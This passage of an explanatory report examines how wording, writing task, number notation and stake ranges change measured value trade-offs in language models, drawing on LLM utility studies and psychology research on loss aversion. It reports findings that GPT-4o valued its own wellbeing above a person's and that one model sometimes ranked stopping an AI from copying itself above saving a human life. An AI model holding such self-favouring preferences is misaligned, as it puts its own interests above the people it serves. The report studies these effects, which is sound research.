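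The rephrasing was also mild. It replaced a question like "Which option do you prefer?" with one like "Which of these choices would you select?" The options stayed the same, so the test could not measure the effect of describing more fully who lives and who dies.

### Stating who dies

The critic reworded the options to state who dies as well as who is saved. In the original version, one option is that 600 Christians are saved and the other is that 500 Muslims are saved. The new version adds to the first option that the 500 Muslims die, and to the second that the 600 Christians die. The critic ran the whole experiment with both versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and published these rates for GPT-4o. Each rate is the value of one life relative to the reference group.

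| Group | Reference group | Original wording | Wording that states who dies | Share of log rate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Japan | 1.87 | 1.21 | 70% |
| United States | Japan | 0.16 | 0.60 | 72% |
| Muslim | atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Christian | atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 | 82% |

One Japanese life was worth 6.2 US lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one, a shift factor of 0.27. The value of one atheist life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4, a factor of 0.24. The last column measures how far each rate moved towards equality on a log scale, where equal valuation (a rate of 1) is zero. On that scale, the new wording removed about 70% of the inequality in the first comparison and 80% in the second.

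The groups stayed in the same order, with Nigeria above Japan and then the United States, and Muslims above atheists and then Christians. But the critic published results for only these six groups, without confidence intervals, and doubted that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from 1.

Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the main result. Mazeika said that repeated runs of the original experiment gave nearly identical rates. The critic's own run with the original wording gave a rate of about 6, compared with roughly 10 in the paper, but the gap between the two wordings was much larger. The comparison also used the same code for both wordings, with the model's reported probabilities instead of sampled answers.

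A smaller test with GPT-4o-mini suggests that rates involving the model itself are just as sensitive to wording. Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish because it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Their prompt offers healthy years of life to "you". The critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued those years most when they went to "you", much less when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant, and less still when they went to "an AI assistant" with no "you". Part of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from the model reading "you" as a person, though the critic published no ratios for this test and did not repeat it on GPT-4o.

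### Is the question about news or a choice?

The critic's explanation for the shift is that GPT-4o doesn't treat the original prompt as a choice between two groups of people. The model has to pick which of two observations describes the better world, and nothing in the prompt specifies that one group dies if the other is saved. GPT-4o may therefore be judging which observation is better news.

The idea came from a strange answer by GPT-4o-mini. Offered either $30 or the rescue of a Muslim who would otherwise die, the model chose the money with a probability of 68%. Its explanation cited the money's tangible benefit and gave no indication that the person would die as a result. When the critic added that the person would die if the model took the money, it chose the rescue more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first.

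Mazeika could not reproduce the original answer, and found that the model nearly always chose to save the person. When the critic tried again with identical prompts, the model's probabilities sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the rescue by about 90 to 10. The example is therefore weak evidence about how the model values money. Both sides also agreed that sums of money ended up near the bottom of the fitted ranking, so the example has little bearing on the trade-off rates between lives.

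Mazeika partly agreed with the main point. He said the prompt was deliberately about news, which the model should judge against whatever it already assumes about the world. A prompt that makes the options exclusive describes different states of the world, so he would not expect exactly the same utilities. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper acknowledges a related problem. Because the prompt sets no shared starting point, a model that treats cancer as already cured might place little value on news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues add that they found little distortion from this in practice.

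The critic replied that the value of a piece of news differs from the value of the life it concerns. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news that a Nigerian has survived it is simply good. Malaria is rare in the United States, so the same news about an American also means that somebody there caught it, perhaps because of an outbreak. A person who valued both lives equally could sensibly prefer the news about the Nigerian.

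In 2006, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised the same issue about experiments on people. They argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can still carry different information, because speakers choose between them for a reason. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about its past from the phrase. Reacting differently to "half full" and "half empty" is therefore not necessarily irrational. The two prompts about lives differ more than this, because they are equivalent only if the reader assumes that the group left out of an option dies.

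Mazeika answered that the malaria example doesn't carry over, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. He also argued that the prompt implies an exclusive choice by describing people "who would otherwise die". The critic said this seemed to contradict his earlier statement, and asked whether the published figure had used that phrase. The released code contains versions of the experiment with and without the phrase, and the notebook that draws the published chart loads the one without it.

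Mazeika did not say which version was correct, and the NeurIPS paper doesn't make this clear, since it describes each outcome only as a number of units of some good. He did say that the sizes of the utilities hardly changed when his team added the phrase. If so, not knowing which version is correct matters less for the published rates, but the critic's explanation becomes harder to accept. The phrase already implies that these people die without the rescue, so under that explanation we would expect adding it to have a larger effect, as a sentence stating the deaths does.

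Mazeika also reported that the rates moved much closer to 1 when the model reasoned before answering. He said the paper would soon include these results, but the NeurIPS version doesn't. If the results hold up, the ten-to-one figures describe only the answers GPT-4o gives without reasoning first.

### Why might the rates have shrunk?

Some simple algebra shows what the extra sentence does. Let s(X) be the utility the model attaches to a statement that a certain number of people from group X are saved, and d(X) the utility of a statement that the same people die. The original prompt compares s(X) with s(Y). In the new prompt, one option is worth s(X) + d(Y) and the other s(Y) + d(X), if the two statements in an option simply add up. The difference between the options is

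[s(X) − d(X)] − [s(Y) − d(Y)]

The new prompt therefore compares how much better it is for each group to live than to die. This is close to what people usually mean by the value of a life. The original prompt measures the same thing only if the model assumes that any group an option leaves out will die.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to news, is that GPT-4o slightly favours any sentence that mentions Nigeria, or slightly disfavours any that mentions Christians, whatever happens to the people in it. This would shift s and d by the same amount, so it would affect the original rates but cancel out of the new ones.

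The results for religion fit this explanation better than the one about news. Terminal illness is no rarer among Christians than among atheists, so a report of Christian patients shouldn't be especially bad news. Yet the gap between Christians and atheists shrank even more than the gap between the United States and Japan. An aversion to the mere mention of a group would still be a kind of bias, but it wouldn't mean the model would let six Christians die to save one atheist.

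The number of people may also have affected the model's choices more once each option described deaths as well as rescues. If the curves became 3.4 times as steep and the gap between them stayed the same, the US rate would fall from 6.2 to 1.7. The published results don't include the slopes, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A simple test would mention both groups in both options without stating that anyone dies, for example by adding that the other group's condition is unknown.

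Whether the shift is an artifact depends on how GPT-4o reads the original prompt. If it reads the prompt as an exclusive choice, the two wordings are equivalent and most of the ten-to-one figure comes from the wording. If it reads the prompt as a question about news, the new wording is a different question and the shift is legitimate, but the original figure was never a rate at which the model would exchange lives. Neither reading supports the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person. The figure of 1.7 is a closer measure of that trade-off, but it also comes from a single wording.

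### The same choices inside five writing tasks

In practice, models usually face such choices in the middle of another task. In the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, the programming work was unrelated to the choice that followed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made the choice part of the task. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and had it argue for one of two outcomes before committing to it. A fifth, neutral version of the prompt set no particular format.

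The 50 outcomes included sums of money, animals saved, gains in power for AI systems, and one death prevented or one healthy year of life added in each of seven world regions. Each model compared every pair 20 times per task, half in each order, for a total of 122,500 answers per model. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted a separate set of utilities for each task and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero.

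The broad ranking of outcomes barely depended on the task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The finer ranking was less stable, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks after correction for multiple testing.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated what they call an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes under each of the five tasks, by dividing one utility by the other. They then divided each pair's largest rate by its smallest. The median across pairs was 2.47, averaged over the models. The table's first three columns of figures concern this measure, and the last gives the lowest rank correlation between any two tasks for the 14 outcomes about human life.

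| Model | Largest ÷ smallest, median pair | Typical gap between two tasks | Largest ÷ smallest, 95th percentile | Lowest rank correlation, human life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 1.30 | 29 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 1.45 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 | 1.52 | 46 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 156 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 1.85 | 76 | 0.96 |

In one study that compared the utility of a human life with that of receiving $1 million or $100 million, the median ratio was 1.89. The study concludes that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one task to another.

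### How much does the figure of 2.47 show?

The largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if the task makes no difference. Five random draws from a normal distribution span about 2.33 standard deviations on average, so if each estimate has a random error of about 20%, the largest will typically be 1.6 times the smallest. Noise alone would produce a ratio of 2.47 if each estimate were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

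Errors that large seem unlikely for most outcomes, because each utility rests on 980 answers per task. But Trhlik and colleagues don't report how much their ratios vary when the same task is run twice, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.47 comes from that variation. In a separate experiment that didn't measure trade-off rates, they had Llama 3.3 70B choose between countries on questions such as which has better vibes. Changing the task altered its choices significantly in 37% of tests, and paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%.

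A typical pair of tasks differed by a factor of 1.55, and the two most extreme tasks by a factor of 2.47. The smaller figure is a better guide to how far a result might move if the model were doing a different task. On a log scale, the larger figure is about twice the smaller one, which is roughly what five scattered values would give whether the scatter was random or real.

The ratio of two utilities is also unstable when the divisor is close to zero. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and another moves from 0.10 to 0.05, the ratio doubles from 20 to 40, although the second utility has barely changed. This may explain why the 95th percentile reaches 156 for Mistral. The measure also ignores signs, so it can miss a real change. If the second outcome moves from 0.10 to −0.10, it has gone from slightly good to slightly bad, but the ratio is still 20.

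The position of zero depends on the task as well. Mistral had a strong preference against "no change" when writing a Reddit post. Suppose two outcomes normally have utilities of 1 and 3, and the Reddit task makes "no change" worse by 1 without affecting either of them. Because "no change" is fixed at zero, their utilities become 2 and 4. Their ratio falls from 3 to 2, although the model's preference between the two outcomes is just as strong.

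A ratio of utilities equals a trade-off rate only if utility grows in proportion to the amount. Otherwise, one outcome can have twice the utility of another without being worth two of it. The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted suggest that utility doesn't grow in proportion. Trhlik and colleagues offered deaths prevented only one at a time, so their data cannot show how many lives in one region match one life in another.

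The same problem affects the comparison with money, where it can make the shift look too small. Suppose, as an invented example, that a life has a utility of 2, $1 million has a utility of 1, and each tenfold increase in money adds 0.2. The life is then worth $100 billion. If another task lowers the life's utility to 1.5, its ratio to $1 million falls only from 2 to 1.5, but its monetary equivalent falls to about $316 million. A ratio of 1.89 could therefore correspond to a much larger shift in dollars. The experiment included five positive sums between $1 and $100 million, so the released data may allow a proper estimate for any outcome valued within that range.

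In a version where Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36. The drop can't be attributed to the lack of reasoning alone, because that version also made the task less prominent. Only the opening line still mentioned the task, and the closing instruction was the same every time.

### What the changes in ranking add

The rankings avoid most of these problems because they don't involve division or a fixed zero. Some still changed with the writing task, most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying and copying itself above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three tasks.

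The rankings also show that a model's median ratio is a poor guide to how consistently it ranks outcomes about human life. Claude had the highest median ratio of the five models but the most stable ranking of these outcomes. Qwen3 had a lower median ratio, but its ranking changed considerably between some tasks.

These changes are less clearly artifacts. In a vlog script, the model writes in the user's voice, so its choice may reflect a prediction of what a vlogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's own preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. The distinction may not matter to someone using the model to write such a script, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to attribute a fixed value to the model. The neutral prompt doesn't avoid the problem. It produced formal, essay-like reasoning, and its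 rankings were among the furthest from those of the other tasks.

Trade-off rates may depend on who asks as well as on what the model is writing. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview found that the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially with who asked and how. That test covered one family of models in a narrow scenario about welfare, and measured preferences rather than trade-off rates between lives.

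## Does it matter whether amounts are numerals or words?

The rewordings so far changed the sentences around an amount, but a researcher also has to decide how to write the amount itself. "100 euros" and "one hundred euros" are the same number in two notations. "50%" and "5 in 10", or "60 minutes" and "one hour", are the same quantity in different forms or units. "Pain of 7 out of 10" and "intense pain" may not be the same quantity, because "intense" has no agreed numerical value.

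If a trade-off rate changes with only the notation or unit, the shift is an artifact, because the amount on offer is the same. When a verbal grade replaces a number, the rate may shift because the word represents a different amount for the model than for the researcher. The direct evidence on trade-offs mostly concerns verbal grades, while studies of notation and units mostly measure accuracy.

### How a model reads an amount

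A model receives an amount as tokens, and how the amount is split depends on the notation and the model. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, show that GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 as the chunks 922, 436 and 38 with punctuation between them, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro receives each digit separately. Number words usually arrive as ordinary vocabulary, so "one hundred" and "100" start out as different tokens that the model then has to connect to the same amount.

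A mistake at that stage could affect a choice. Suppose a model treats an amount x written in words as if it were kx. A switch point at s then moves to s/k, a shift factor of 1/k. If "one hundred euros" counted as 90 euros, the measured price would rise by 11%. If the model instead read some amounts as too high and others as too low, the curve would flatten but the switch point would stay roughly the same.

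Models sometimes encode a number's size internally but fail to use it when they answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger when only one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven small open models were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. When both numbers had the same notation, the models made no mistakes. However, a simple classifier trained on the small models' internal activity picked the larger number in at least 93% of the mixed-notation pairs.

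The choice of unit can also distort comparisons. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Most errors occurred when the quantities were close. For pairs of metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model. Two cues, which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit, explained 76%. Reliance on the numeral might therefore raise the measured price of a wait when it is written as 60 minutes rather than one hour, while reliance on the unit might lower it.

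### Accuracy with unusual notation

Reddy and colleagues ran the broadest test of notation, using 336 arithmetic problems. They rewrote the problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and with six styles of separator. Changing the script cut the accuracy of four large models by 66% to 87% on average. Trouble recognising the digits wasn't the main cause, since the same models correctly converted 77% to 92% of test numbers into ordinary digits.

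Separators mattered less. When any output format counted as correct, most of the large models handled the six separator styles about as well as plain digits, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Accuracy fell sharply when the models also had to write their answers in the same style, and it was lowest for the European style (922.436,38). Reddy and colleagues suggest this is because models have mostly seen digits grouped by full stops in internet addresses rather than in arithmetic.

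Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared digits with number words directly in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They tested 13 embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for search engines and similar tools. Given a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the model had to match it to an answer mentioning 20% rather than one mentioning 5%. Accuracy averaged 54%, barely above chance. Most models did slightly better when the numbers were in words. Writing 8% instead of 0.08 made little difference on average, with accuracies of about 60% and 58%, but one finance model scored 68% with the percent sign and 58% with the decimal.

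Both studies measure accuracy, not how models value amounts. Deciding whether €20 is enough for an hour's wait requires only a rough sense of the amount, so a model could fail at eight-digit multiplication in Thai numerals and still have the same switch point in both scripts. A model could also convert "twenty" to 20 perfectly and still prefer an offer written with one over the same offer written with the other.

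### The points-and-pain game

Keeling and colleagues made an early direct comparison of numbers and words in a trade-off. In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise points. In the pain version, picking 3 also brings a momentary feeling of pain. In the pleasure version, picking 2 brings a momentary feeling of pleasure but one point fewer than picking 3.

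Some prompts gave the intensity of the pain or pleasure as a number from 1 to 10, on a scale where 0 meant none and 10 the most imaginable. Others used eight verbal grades: extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense, and "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. Nine models answered each prompt 50 times. In a control with no pain or pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

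Four of the models had at least one switch, meaning that most answers moved from maximising points to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the pain or pleasure became intense enough.

| Model | Pain, 0–10 scale | Pain, verbal grades | Pleasure, 0–10 scale | Pleasure, verbal grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switch | Switch, reversed at "excruciating" | Switch | Switch |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switch | Switch | None | None |
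| GPT-4o | Switch | None | Switch | Switch, about even at "exhilarating" |
| GPT-4o mini | None | None | None | Switch |

GPT-4o had a switch point for pain in only one of the two formats, numerals or words, and the same was true of GPT-4o mini for pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B had no clear switch point, but it gave up points more often as the numerical pain rating rose. When pain was graded in words, it prioritized points at every level of pain.

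Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". It also chose pleasure more often when the pleasure was "extremely mild" than when it was "mild". Keeling and colleagues conclude that the model didn't register the intended differences between the grades. The model may have responded to the word "extremely", which would explain both results, but they did not test this.

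Amounts given in words can also trigger safety training. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals as choices against maximising points. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no measure of whether a model seeks points, but it means that part of this model's apparent preference for intense pleasure comes from refusals to play.

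### Why the two switch points can't be equated

Keeling and colleagues don't compare the scales numerically, because the numerical scale has ten levels and the verbal scale has eight. Rescaling wouldn't solve the problem, because fitting a curve to the verbal grades requires numbering them from 1 to 8, which assumes that every step is the same size. A switch halfway between "moderate" and "intense" then lies at 4.5, or at 5.5 if the grades are stretched evenly over the range from 1 to 10. But if the model takes "moderate" to mean 3 and "intense" to mean 8, the switch could be anywhere between 3 and 8.

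Models don't seem to treat words for amounts as evenly spaced. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and recorded the share of time the model then set. Ten such words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, "moderately" led to 45%, and "drastically" led to 70%.

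Tabach's second experiment suggests that measuring each word's number once wouldn't give a reliable way to convert between the scales, because the numbers depend on the context. When the prompt stated that the current share was 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%. The words were adverbs in a planning task, not grades of pain, but the result gives no reason to expect that a conversion measured in one task would hold in another.

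In the game, too, the prompts differ in more than the grade. Every numerical prompt explains its scale and mentions the worst pain or greatest pleasure imaginable, even when the rating is 1. The verbal prompts contain no such phrase. The extra text could give the feeling more weight, as longer descriptions seemed to do in the hotel study.

### A contradiction that no conversion can explain

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, repeated the game with Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from 2024, again using 50 runs per intensity. The model almost always avoided pain on both scales, choosing 3 in none of its valid answers with numbers and in 0.5% with words. For pleasure, the format reversed its choice. The model gave up a point for pleasure in 97.8% of answers when the intensity was a number, but in only one of 400 answers (0.25%) when it was described in words.

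Uneven spacing can't account for this. Only 11 valid answers on the numerical scale did not choose the pleasure, so even if all of them came at the lowest rating, most answers at that rating still chose it. The model would therefore give up a point for pleasure of 1 out of 10 but not for "exhilarating" pleasure, which on any sensible reading is at least 1 out of 10.

Gemma's choices shifted greatly between the two scales, but the shift in its trade-off rate for pleasure could not be measured. Its answers hardly varied with the intensity of the pleasure, so neither scale produced a switch point. Gemma may have responded to the presence of a rating scale and not to the pleasure on offer. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) warns of a related risk in this kind of game, that models may rely on the everyday meaning of the words or just compare intensity levels.

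No one appears to have published a comparison of numbers and verbal grades on a current frontier model. The older results are good evidence that the two are not interchangeable, but they give little indication of how large the difference is today.

### Models that turn down round sums

Models can respond unusually to particular amounts even when every amount is in digits. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or decline money on a user's behalf in return for waiting, walking, hunger or pain. The offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 logarithmic steps, with each offer about 9.6% larger than the last. Some models tended to reject €10, €100 and €1,000 while accepting nearby amounts. The pattern was clearest for DeepSeek V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment, and for Llama 3.3 70B when the user had to wait for food.

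Cedro and colleagues fit a logistic curve that assumes acceptance never falls as the money increases. They don't report how much the rejected round sums affect their prices, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. A logistic fit matches the total number of acceptances, so each missing acceptance moves the switch point up by about one step. If a model rejects everything below €2 and accepts everything above it except the three round sums, the fitted switch point is about €2.60, a shift factor of 1.3.

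The fitted slope is distorted more. The model's real response jumps vertically at €2, but the fitted slope is only about 1.2, mainly because the refusals at €100 and €1,000 are so far from the switch point. Using that slope to convert a framing gap into a shift factor would greatly overstate the shift. Adding a lapse term to the curve, or leaving out the three sums, would avoid most of the distortion.

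The choice of grid matters even more. With a grid of €1, €10, €100 and €1,000, this imaginary model would reject every offer and appear to have no price below €1,000. Powers of ten are a natural choice for amounts that span several orders of magnitude, so this problem could affect studies of lives as well as money.

These models may be rejecting an odd phrase rather than a round amount. The prompt template states each offer as a number of euros "and" a number of cents, so €10 presumably appeared as "10 euros and 0 cents". Almost no other offer on the grid would have had zero cents. Offering "10 euros" or "20 euros and 0 cents" would help to separate the two explanations. Asking for reasoning before the answer greatly reduced the rejections in DeepSeek and Mixtral, which suggests that the rejections don't reflect a considered judgement about the money.

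### Favoured numbers

Models also pick some numbers more often than others when nothing depends on the choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), one model picked 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of requests. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97% of requests.

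Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found similar preferences without asking the models to choose at random. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79% among the numbers from 1 to 30, while the larger Qwen3-8B split its choice almost evenly between 15 and 17.

Some of this comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) directly calculated the probability of every number for 18 families of open models. Before this training, models chose multiples of 10 about as often as if every number were equally likely. Afterwards, they chose them at most 12% as often, and almost never chose the lowest or highest number allowed.

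These number preferences don't necessarily explain the rejected round sums, because picking a number and judging an offer are different tasks. A model may avoid 50 when asked for a random number because 50 doesn't look random, but that is no reason to refuse €50. The preferences matter most directly when a model has to state a price or a rating itself. An average of such answers may partly reflect which numbers the model tends to write.

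Digit preferences could also affect a forced choice whose options are labelled with numbers. In the points-and-pain game, the option with the most points is always 3, and 3 was the most common choice between 1 and 5 in 30 of Ansari's 33 tests of trained models. If a preference for 3 added 1 to the log-odds of picking it, the switch point would rise by 1 divided by the slope. On the numerical pain scale, that is about 0.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.7 for Command R+ and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has measured this preference within the game, but changing which digit carries the most points would reveal it.

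### An experiment on notation alone

No published study seems to have changed only how an amount is written in a value trade-off and measured the resulting rate. A benchmark of risky choices does change how its probabilities are written, and this report covers its results later, alongside the size of the trade-off rates.

A suitable test would offer a model the same nine amounts, from €5 to €80, in digits and in words for one trade-off, such as money for an hour's wait. Each question would start a new conversation, and only the amount and its format would change. The amounts should be in whole euros, some round and some not. Separately, the model would convert each amount in words to digits, to show whether it had misread any.

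If the slope is 2 and the switch point is near €20, 50 answers per amount in each notation would be enough to estimate the shift factor between digits and words to within roughly 20%, and 200 answers to within about 9%. Running the digit version twice would show how much the rate varies between identical runs.

The same design works for units, by comparing "60 minutes" with "one hour" while keeping the money in digits. If the wording of the time and the money changed together, a shift could come from either. The test should also cover models that divide numbers into tokens differently, since a shift factor of 1 for a model that treats "922" as one token may not hold for one that splits it into three.

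## Does the range of stakes offered move the switch point?

A researcher pricing an hour's wait may get one price from offers of $10 to $200 and another from offers of $10 to $1,000, even if the wording and notation stay the same. The model's response to each offer may depend on the other offers in view, so that it accepts $100 in the narrow range and rejects it in the wide one. Or its answers may stay the same, and only the researcher's estimate from them changes.

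Asking each question in a fresh conversation rules out the first cause. This is harder to do with people, who remember earlier questions. Psychologists have disagreed over which cause explains a well-known result about loss aversion.

### Judging an amount by its neighbours

Range-frequency theory, which comes from the psychologist Allen Parducci, describes how people judge an amount when they have seen others. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write it as a weighted average of two positions:

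R = (S − Smin) / (Smax − Smin)

F = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

J = wR + (1 − w)F

S is the amount being judged, and Smin and Smax are the smallest and largest amounts. R is the position of S within that range. F is the rank of S, where i is its place among the N amounts sorted from smallest to largest. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts relative to F, and J is the resulting judgement.

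An offer of $100 is 47% of the way up a range from $10 to $200 ($90 out of $190), but only 9% of the way up a range from $10 to $1,000. Its rank depends on the other offers in the grid. If the narrow grid is $10, $50, $100, $150 and $200, and the wide one is $10, $50, $100, $500 and $1,000, $100 is the middle offer in both and F is 0.5. With equal weights on range and rank, J falls from 0.49 in the narrow grid to 0.30 in the wide one.

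Suppose a chooser switches at $100 on the narrow grid and, on the wide grid, switches at the offer that seems just as large. If only the range counts, the switch point rises to $479. If range and rank have equal weight, it rises to $334, and if only the rank counts, it stays at $100. In this example, the theory allows a shift factor from 1 to 4.8, depending on the weighting w.

Tripp and Brown tested the theory on students who each received 69 payments averaging 14 credits. One group got mostly high payments with a few low ones, and the other got mostly low payments with a few high ones. Although the totals were identical, the first group rated its satisfaction with individual payments at 4.49 out of 7 on average, and the second at 3.77. A formula combining range and rank fitted 21 of the 37 students best, while range alone and rank alone fitted eight each. These satisfaction ratings support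 the theory's account of judgement, but they don't show that a switch point would move.

*Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) proposes that people value money entirely by rank, with no fixed internal scale. They compare an amount with a sample of others drawn from memory, and its value is the share of the sample that it exceeds. If the sample is $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 exceeds two of the five and has a value of 2/5. The sample can mix amounts from the current task with amounts remembered from elsewhere.

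A switch point that moves with the range isn't always a mistake. If a prompt shows offers up to $1,000, a model could reasonably infer that the hour is worth a lot to whoever is paying, and require a higher payment.

### Loss aversion that depends on the other bets

The rate of loss aversion in coin-flip bets, or the possible gain required per dollar of possible loss, is usually written λ. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, asked people to accept or reject such bets and varied the ranges of the gains and losses. They fitted

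log-odds of accepting = b0 + bG × gain − bL × loss

to each person's answers and took λ as bL/bG. An earlier experiment with gains up to $40 and losses up to $20 had found a median λ of 1.93. Under decision by sampling, the ranges alone would produce a rate of 2, because a $10 loss ranks as high among those losses as a $20 gain does among those gains.

The table gives the median λ in each of the four experiments. The shift factor is the rate with the wider range of gains divided by the rate with the wider range of losses.

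| Experiment | Wider gains | Equal ranges | Wider losses | Shift factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, $20 and $40 limits | 1.79 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| Exact repeat | 1.59 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| Online, $20 and $60 limits | 2.28 | not tested | 1.01 | 2.3 |
| In person, one bet played for real money | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 1.9 |

Loss aversion appeared when the gains had the wider range and mostly vanished when the ranges were equal. It reversed in three of the four experiments when the losses had the wider range. But the shifts were smaller than decision by sampling predicts. If only the bets in the experiment counted, the shift factor would be 4 with the $20 and $40 limits and 9 with the $20 and $60 limits. Walasek and Stewart suggest that memories of real gains and losses mix with those from the experiment. They also suspect that people who saw losses of up to $60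 and gains of up to $20 may have rejected most of the bets or changed their strategy.

Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that the groups had judged different bets (*No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, 2021). When they analysed only the bets that every group saw, the differences in λ disappeared.

Different bets could produce the original result even if the chooser ignores the range. Suppose a chooser's log-odds of accepting are proportional to the square root of the gain minus the square root of the loss, so a gain and a loss of the same size matter equally. A square-root curve gets flatter as amounts grow, but the formula above fits straight lines to it. When the gains run up to $40 and the losses only to $20, an extra dollar of gain therefore adds less, on average, than an extra dollar of loss takes away. If the choices are noisy enough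 for every bet to count about equally in the fit, the estimated λ is 1.41. With the ranges swapped, it is 0.71. The same chooser produces a shift factor of 2, about what Walasek and Stewart found.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) replied in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*. They agreed that estimates of λ from different bets can't be compared, but pointed out that people had accepted the shared bets at very different rates depending on which other bets they saw. The square-root chooser would accept a given bet equally often in every group, so a fixed value curve can't explain the difference. *Losing my loss aversion* reports a matching pattern for bets with equal gains and losses, which most people rejected when gains had the wider range and most accepted when losses did.

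Walasek and colleagues also doubted that estimating λ from the shared bets could reveal much. In the first experiment, only $12, $16 and $20 occurred in both ranges, which leaves nine shared bets out of 64. Even large sets of bets gave unreliable estimates. The researchers randomly split an existing dataset of risky choices and estimated each person's λ separately from each half. People who ranked in the middle on one half could rank almost anywhere on the other.

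André and de Langhe (2021), in *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, answered that the reply offered no new insight into where loss aversion comes from or how stable it is. They may well be right, but a switch point is a different quantity from loss aversion. In the fitted formula, the gain that makes a loss of L just acceptable is (bL × L − b0)/bG. If seeing other bets changes b0, the general willingness to gamble, this gain changes even if λ doesn't. The acceptance rates are therefore good evidence that the range moves people's switch points, whether or not it changes their loss aversion.

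*Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* uses a design that would suit language models better. It compares two groups of 54 people. Both groups saw losses of $5 to $20, but one saw gains of $5 to $20 and the other saw gains of $10 to $40. Only the range of gains differs, and the groups share enough bets to compare their choices on identical ones.

### Feelings about money, rated alone and together

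The language-model studies of pain, waiting and lives each used a fixed range of stakes, so they can't show how far a wider range would move the switch point. The closest evidence comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which varied whether the model could see other amounts but kept the range the same. Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg told models that they had won or lost between £0.20 and £12 on a coin-flip bet, and asked how this would feel on a scale from −50 to +50.

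Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one at a time with their earlier answers in view, or all together in one list. Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times per condition and fitted the curve

rating = β × amount^ρ

separately to gains and losses. An exponent ρ of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling it raises the rating by only 15%. The last two columns below follow from the fitted curves for gains.

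| Model | Presentation | ρ, gains | ρ, losses | Rating of a £1 gain | Rating of a £12 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
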